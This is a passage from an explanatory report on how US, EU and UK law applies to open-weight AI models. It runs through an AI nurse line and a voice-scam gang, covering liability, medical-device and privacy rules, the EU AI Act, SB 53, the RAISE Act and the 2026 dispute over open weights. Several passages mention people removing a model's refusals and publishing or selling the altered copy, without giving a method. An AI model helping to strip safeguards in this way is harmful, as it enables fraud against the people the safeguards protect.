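In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 also forbids most calls in an artificial or recorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Recipients can sue without proving fraud, for $500 a call or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A gang that made 1,000 such calls could owe $500,000, though recipients would have to identify the gang to sue it. The nurse line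 can answer calls in a synthetic voice under this rule, but it generally needs a patient's consent to call back in one, apart from some narrow exemptions for health care.

### When a supplier of tools is liable

Two Supreme Court cases show how American criminal law treats people who supply criminals. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the court cleared people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers, because the evidence did not show that they knew of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that kept selling large quantities of morphine to a doctor who was supplying addicts. Sugar has many ordinary uses, but morphine is a restricted drug, and the size of the doctor's orders should have warned the company.

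A developer that publishes a general-purpose model is much more like the sugar seller. The Supreme Court was similarly lenient in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), holding that social-media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it was among their many users. A host that knowingly keeps running a model for a scam operation is closer to the drug company.

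In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried a broader theory, accusing Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to deceive people because one of its tools could produce detailed fake reviews. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the tool, but the commission, under new leadership, cancelled the order in December 2025. After that reversal, there is little reason to expect the commission to pursue a developer just because criminals could use its model.

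Britain's Fraud Act fits the problem more closely. It punishes anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an "article", including a computer program, knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud or intending that someone use it for fraud. Someone who fine-tuned a model on scam calls and sold it to gangs would be an obvious target for prosecution. The case against someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the copy is weaker, because some people want the altered model for legitimate work. A prosecutor would probably need other evidence, such as an advertisement on a cybercrime forum.

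### The nurse line

In both the United States and the European Union, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. A developer that releases a general-purpose model without medical claims is therefore not usually selling a medical device, but an organisation that offers the same model to the public for triage may be selling one.

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals from medical device rules, provided the professionals can review the reasons for its recommendations. Software that advises patients does not qualify, but Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance says the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules on questionnaires that recommend a suitable type of health facility. A nurse line with fixed questions fits this description quite well, and better than one in which a language model talks freely and may suggest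 a diagnosis. A deployer's design choices can therefore change which rules apply. The EU is stricter. Under its Medical Device Regulation, an outside body must generally assess software before launch if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

Which privacy laws apply to a symptom line depends on who runs it. HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, covers most health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient information for them. A hospital that uses a host to run the model needs a contract that obliges the host to protect callers' information. If the hospital runs downloaded weights on its own computers, it has one fewer company to trust, which is an advantage of open-weight models. A technology company that runs a symptom line on its own behalf may fall outside HIPAA, but consumer-protection law still applies to it.

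A nurse who takes over a call owes the caller the care that a reasonably competent nurse would provide, regardless of the software's summary, and her employer is normally liable for her mistakes. When the software gives the advice alone, a claimant is more likely to argue that the organisation was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it. The organisation can't easily blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

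In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to give patients clinical information by telephone must disclose this at the start and end of the call, unless a licensed professional reviews the message. Since January 2026, the state has also prohibited developers and deployers from letting AI imply that it holds a health-care licence, so a service that introduced its synthetic voice as "your nurse" could be breaking the law.

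Colorado's revised AI act, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It replaces a 2024 law that Holland & Knight (2026) calls the first in the United States to impose broad duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI. The new act covers software that uses personal data and materially influences important decisions. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists health care among the areas covered.

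Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift away from broad risk assessments. Deployers have to tell people about the software, explain decisions that go against them, and offer corrections and human review. A nurse line that decides who gets an appointment would probably have to do these things. It is less clear whether general advice to rest at home counts as a decision about someone's care. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the act gives callers no private right to sue. The act also voids contract clauses that would make one company cover the liability another incurs through its own discriminatory use of such software.

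### Four roles in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to separating duties for the model from duties for the application. It distinguishes between those who supply a general-purpose model, those who build a system on it, and those who use the system.

| Role | Who it is in the nurse line | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer that released the weights | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
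| Model modifier | Anyone who fine-tunes the weights very heavily | The same duties, but only for the modification |
| System provider | The organisation that builds the line and offers it under its own name | If the system is high-risk, risk management, testing, documentation and a design that allows human oversight |
| Deployer | The organisation that runs the line | If the system is high-risk, following its instructions, assigning competent staff and keeping logs for at least six months |

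A health organisation that builds and runs its own AI phone line is both system provider and deployer. The line would be high-risk if it triaged emergency patients, a use the Act lists, or if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment. The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet, and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A duty to make sure callers know they are talking to an AI has applied since August 2026.

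The Act also bans AI systems that use deception to distort people's decisions and cause them significant harm. The scam service almost certainly breaks this rule, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Model providers have had duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. A developer that publishes the weights under an open licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation or give system providers a separate information package. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers who charge for the model or restrict its use, for instance to research, do not get the exemption, so some models that people call open do not qualify.

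The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models. Developers of such models have to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight for each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model in the Hong Kong triage study, uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

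6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is only a third of the threshold, so DeepSeek-V3 would not count as a systemic risk on compute alone.

The threshold for modifiers is even less likely to matter. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes a model provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the nurse line fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 on 10 million tokens of call transcripts. That would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/500,000 of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute, so the person who does it would usually escape a provider's duties too. The threshold sensibly spares small health organisations a model developer's paperwork, but the compute used to change a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is.

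### Paying for defective software

The AI Act regulates conduct but does not provide for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people injured by defective products claim compensation, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that its manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume either point once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

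Suppose a commercial nurse line tells a man having a heart attack to wait, because the underlying model tends to dismiss chest pain. He could claim against the company behind the line, as manufacturer of the finished product. If that company had built the model into the line, he could also claim against the model's developer, as manufacturer of a defective component.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a university had published the model for free, the patient could not claim against it, but he could still claim in full against the company that built the nurse line. The company therefore has a strong reason to test a free model before using it.

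A business that gives its weights away could still be releasing them commercially if it hopes free downloads will bring customers to its paid service. Software provided in exchange for personal data can also be commercial. Courts have not yet had to decide when an open-weight release counts as commercial, and the licence alone will not determine the answer.

The retired man could not recover his £8,000 under the directive, even if the developer had sold the model and it was obviously defective. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses like his.

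### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

American rules aimed at models grew out of the dispute over SB 1047, the California bill that Ng and Howard opposed. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and versions fine-tuned at a cost of over $10 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to assess each model before release, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down.

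The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown duty would deter people from building on open models, because the models might stop working. Lawmakers limited the duty to models under the developer's control. But developers also had to take reasonable precautions against "unsafe post-training modifications". That is worrying for a company that publishes its weights, because it cannot see what people do with them.

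Yoshua Bengio argued for the bill in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an article that the bill sponsor's office helped arrange. Bengio called the bill a bare minimum and argued that companies should not evaluate their own work. The bill left developers to choose their own safety measures and mostly turned promises they had already made into law. Bengio cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images. Its terms of use forbade this, but nobody could take the model back. Bengio concluded that a democratic process, not the most reckless company, should decide how much risk is acceptable before a release.

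Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that the bill singled out expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings, which is close to the argument that safety depends on the application.

California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing weights counts as a release, so open models are not exempt, but the law does not require developers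 to get permission before releasing one.

New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, now largely follows the Californian law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the same two levels of duty. "Large frontier developers" have the heaviest duties, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives the same $500 million revenue threshold. A small company that releases a very capable open model would therefore have lighter duties than a large one with the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York gave its financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

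The future of these state laws is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

### Federal testing

The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to qualify. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

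*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the plan would not cover open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the government might still review such a model later if its abilities jumped. The exemption made some sense while open models were clearly weaker, but it looks much worse now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a leading closed model at attacking simulated networks. A developer can still correct a closed model after release, so if the government can test only some models beforehand, testing the open ones is more important.

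Publishing the weights also weakens the government's other powers. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Such an order could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

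In September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump, which he called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors but none for finishing the audits. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, so the auditors could in principle examine how they decide what to release.

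Congress was considering stronger rules in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which has become law. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. As described, that liability might not cover the scam, because the model does what the gang intends.

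### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese models. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the government not to restrict open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* attributes the letter to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, while *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. It eventually had 235 signatories, including Google and OpenAI, which joined late.

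The letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects many people. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Some evidence supports part of this argument. Most of the experiments on filtering and fine-tuning depended on access to weights, and Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in after closed ones refused to help.

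Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses. He proposed compulsory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt.

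Amodei also rejected the letter's suggestion that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology a model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wants tests to settle this question. But how quickly a society would respond is much harder to measure before release than what a model enables an attacker to do, so tests would not settle the whole disagreement.

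Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using safety to shape rules that would protect its business from competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. A test with the same rules for both could still be harder for open models to pass, because testers should assume that criminals will remove an open model's refusals. That would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also help Anthropic's sales.

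The letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to organisations that run their own models, and Microsoft earns money by hosting models. A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. The charge of regulatory capture would be more convincing against an outright ban on open models, which Amodei opposes, than against a test that independent people design and that exempts small developers of less capable models.

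Both sides argued mainly about American competitiveness, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Even if Congress adopted Amodei's proposal in full, a model that passed every test could still be used to phone the retired man.

### Harms outside both kinds of rule

Ordinary fraud falls below the thresholds in the rules for models. SB 53 includes theft by false pretences among the things a model might do without meaningful human oversight, but it treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. At about $10,000 per victim, the gang would have to defraud about 100,000 people, and the thefts would have to count as one incident. Rules for applications formally cover the scam, but they work only if the gang obeys them or the police catch it.

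In Britain, the retired man can probably get his money back from the banks under the refund rule, which applies regardless of the model. An American victim is worse off because federal rules generally protect customers when someone else takes money from their account without permission, but not when a scammer tricks them into sending it themselves.

Intimate images also call for rules that apply to neither the model nor the application. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law can limit the spread of an image even if someone made it with a five-year-old model on a laptop, but it does little about images that are never published, which can still distress the people depicted if they find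 out.

New rules for developers also don't affect copies already in use, and officials may not know where those copies are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widespread in the American economy and that much of their use was hard to track. A developer can announce a dangerous flaw, but it has no list of the deployers, such as nurse lines, that need to know about it.

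A flaw of this kind can do great harm without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose 500 small American nurse lines use the same free model, which misses an unusual presentation of heart attack, and each line loses one patient a year because of it. That is 500 deaths a year, but no incident involves more than one, and SB 53 does not include bad medical advice among its catastrophic risks. Each organisation may have tested its line with reasonable care and found nothing, because the flaw appears so rarely. If the lines fall within the FDA's policy of leaving triage questionnaires alone, the agency will not normally expect reports of the deaths, so nobody is likely to notice that they have the same cause.
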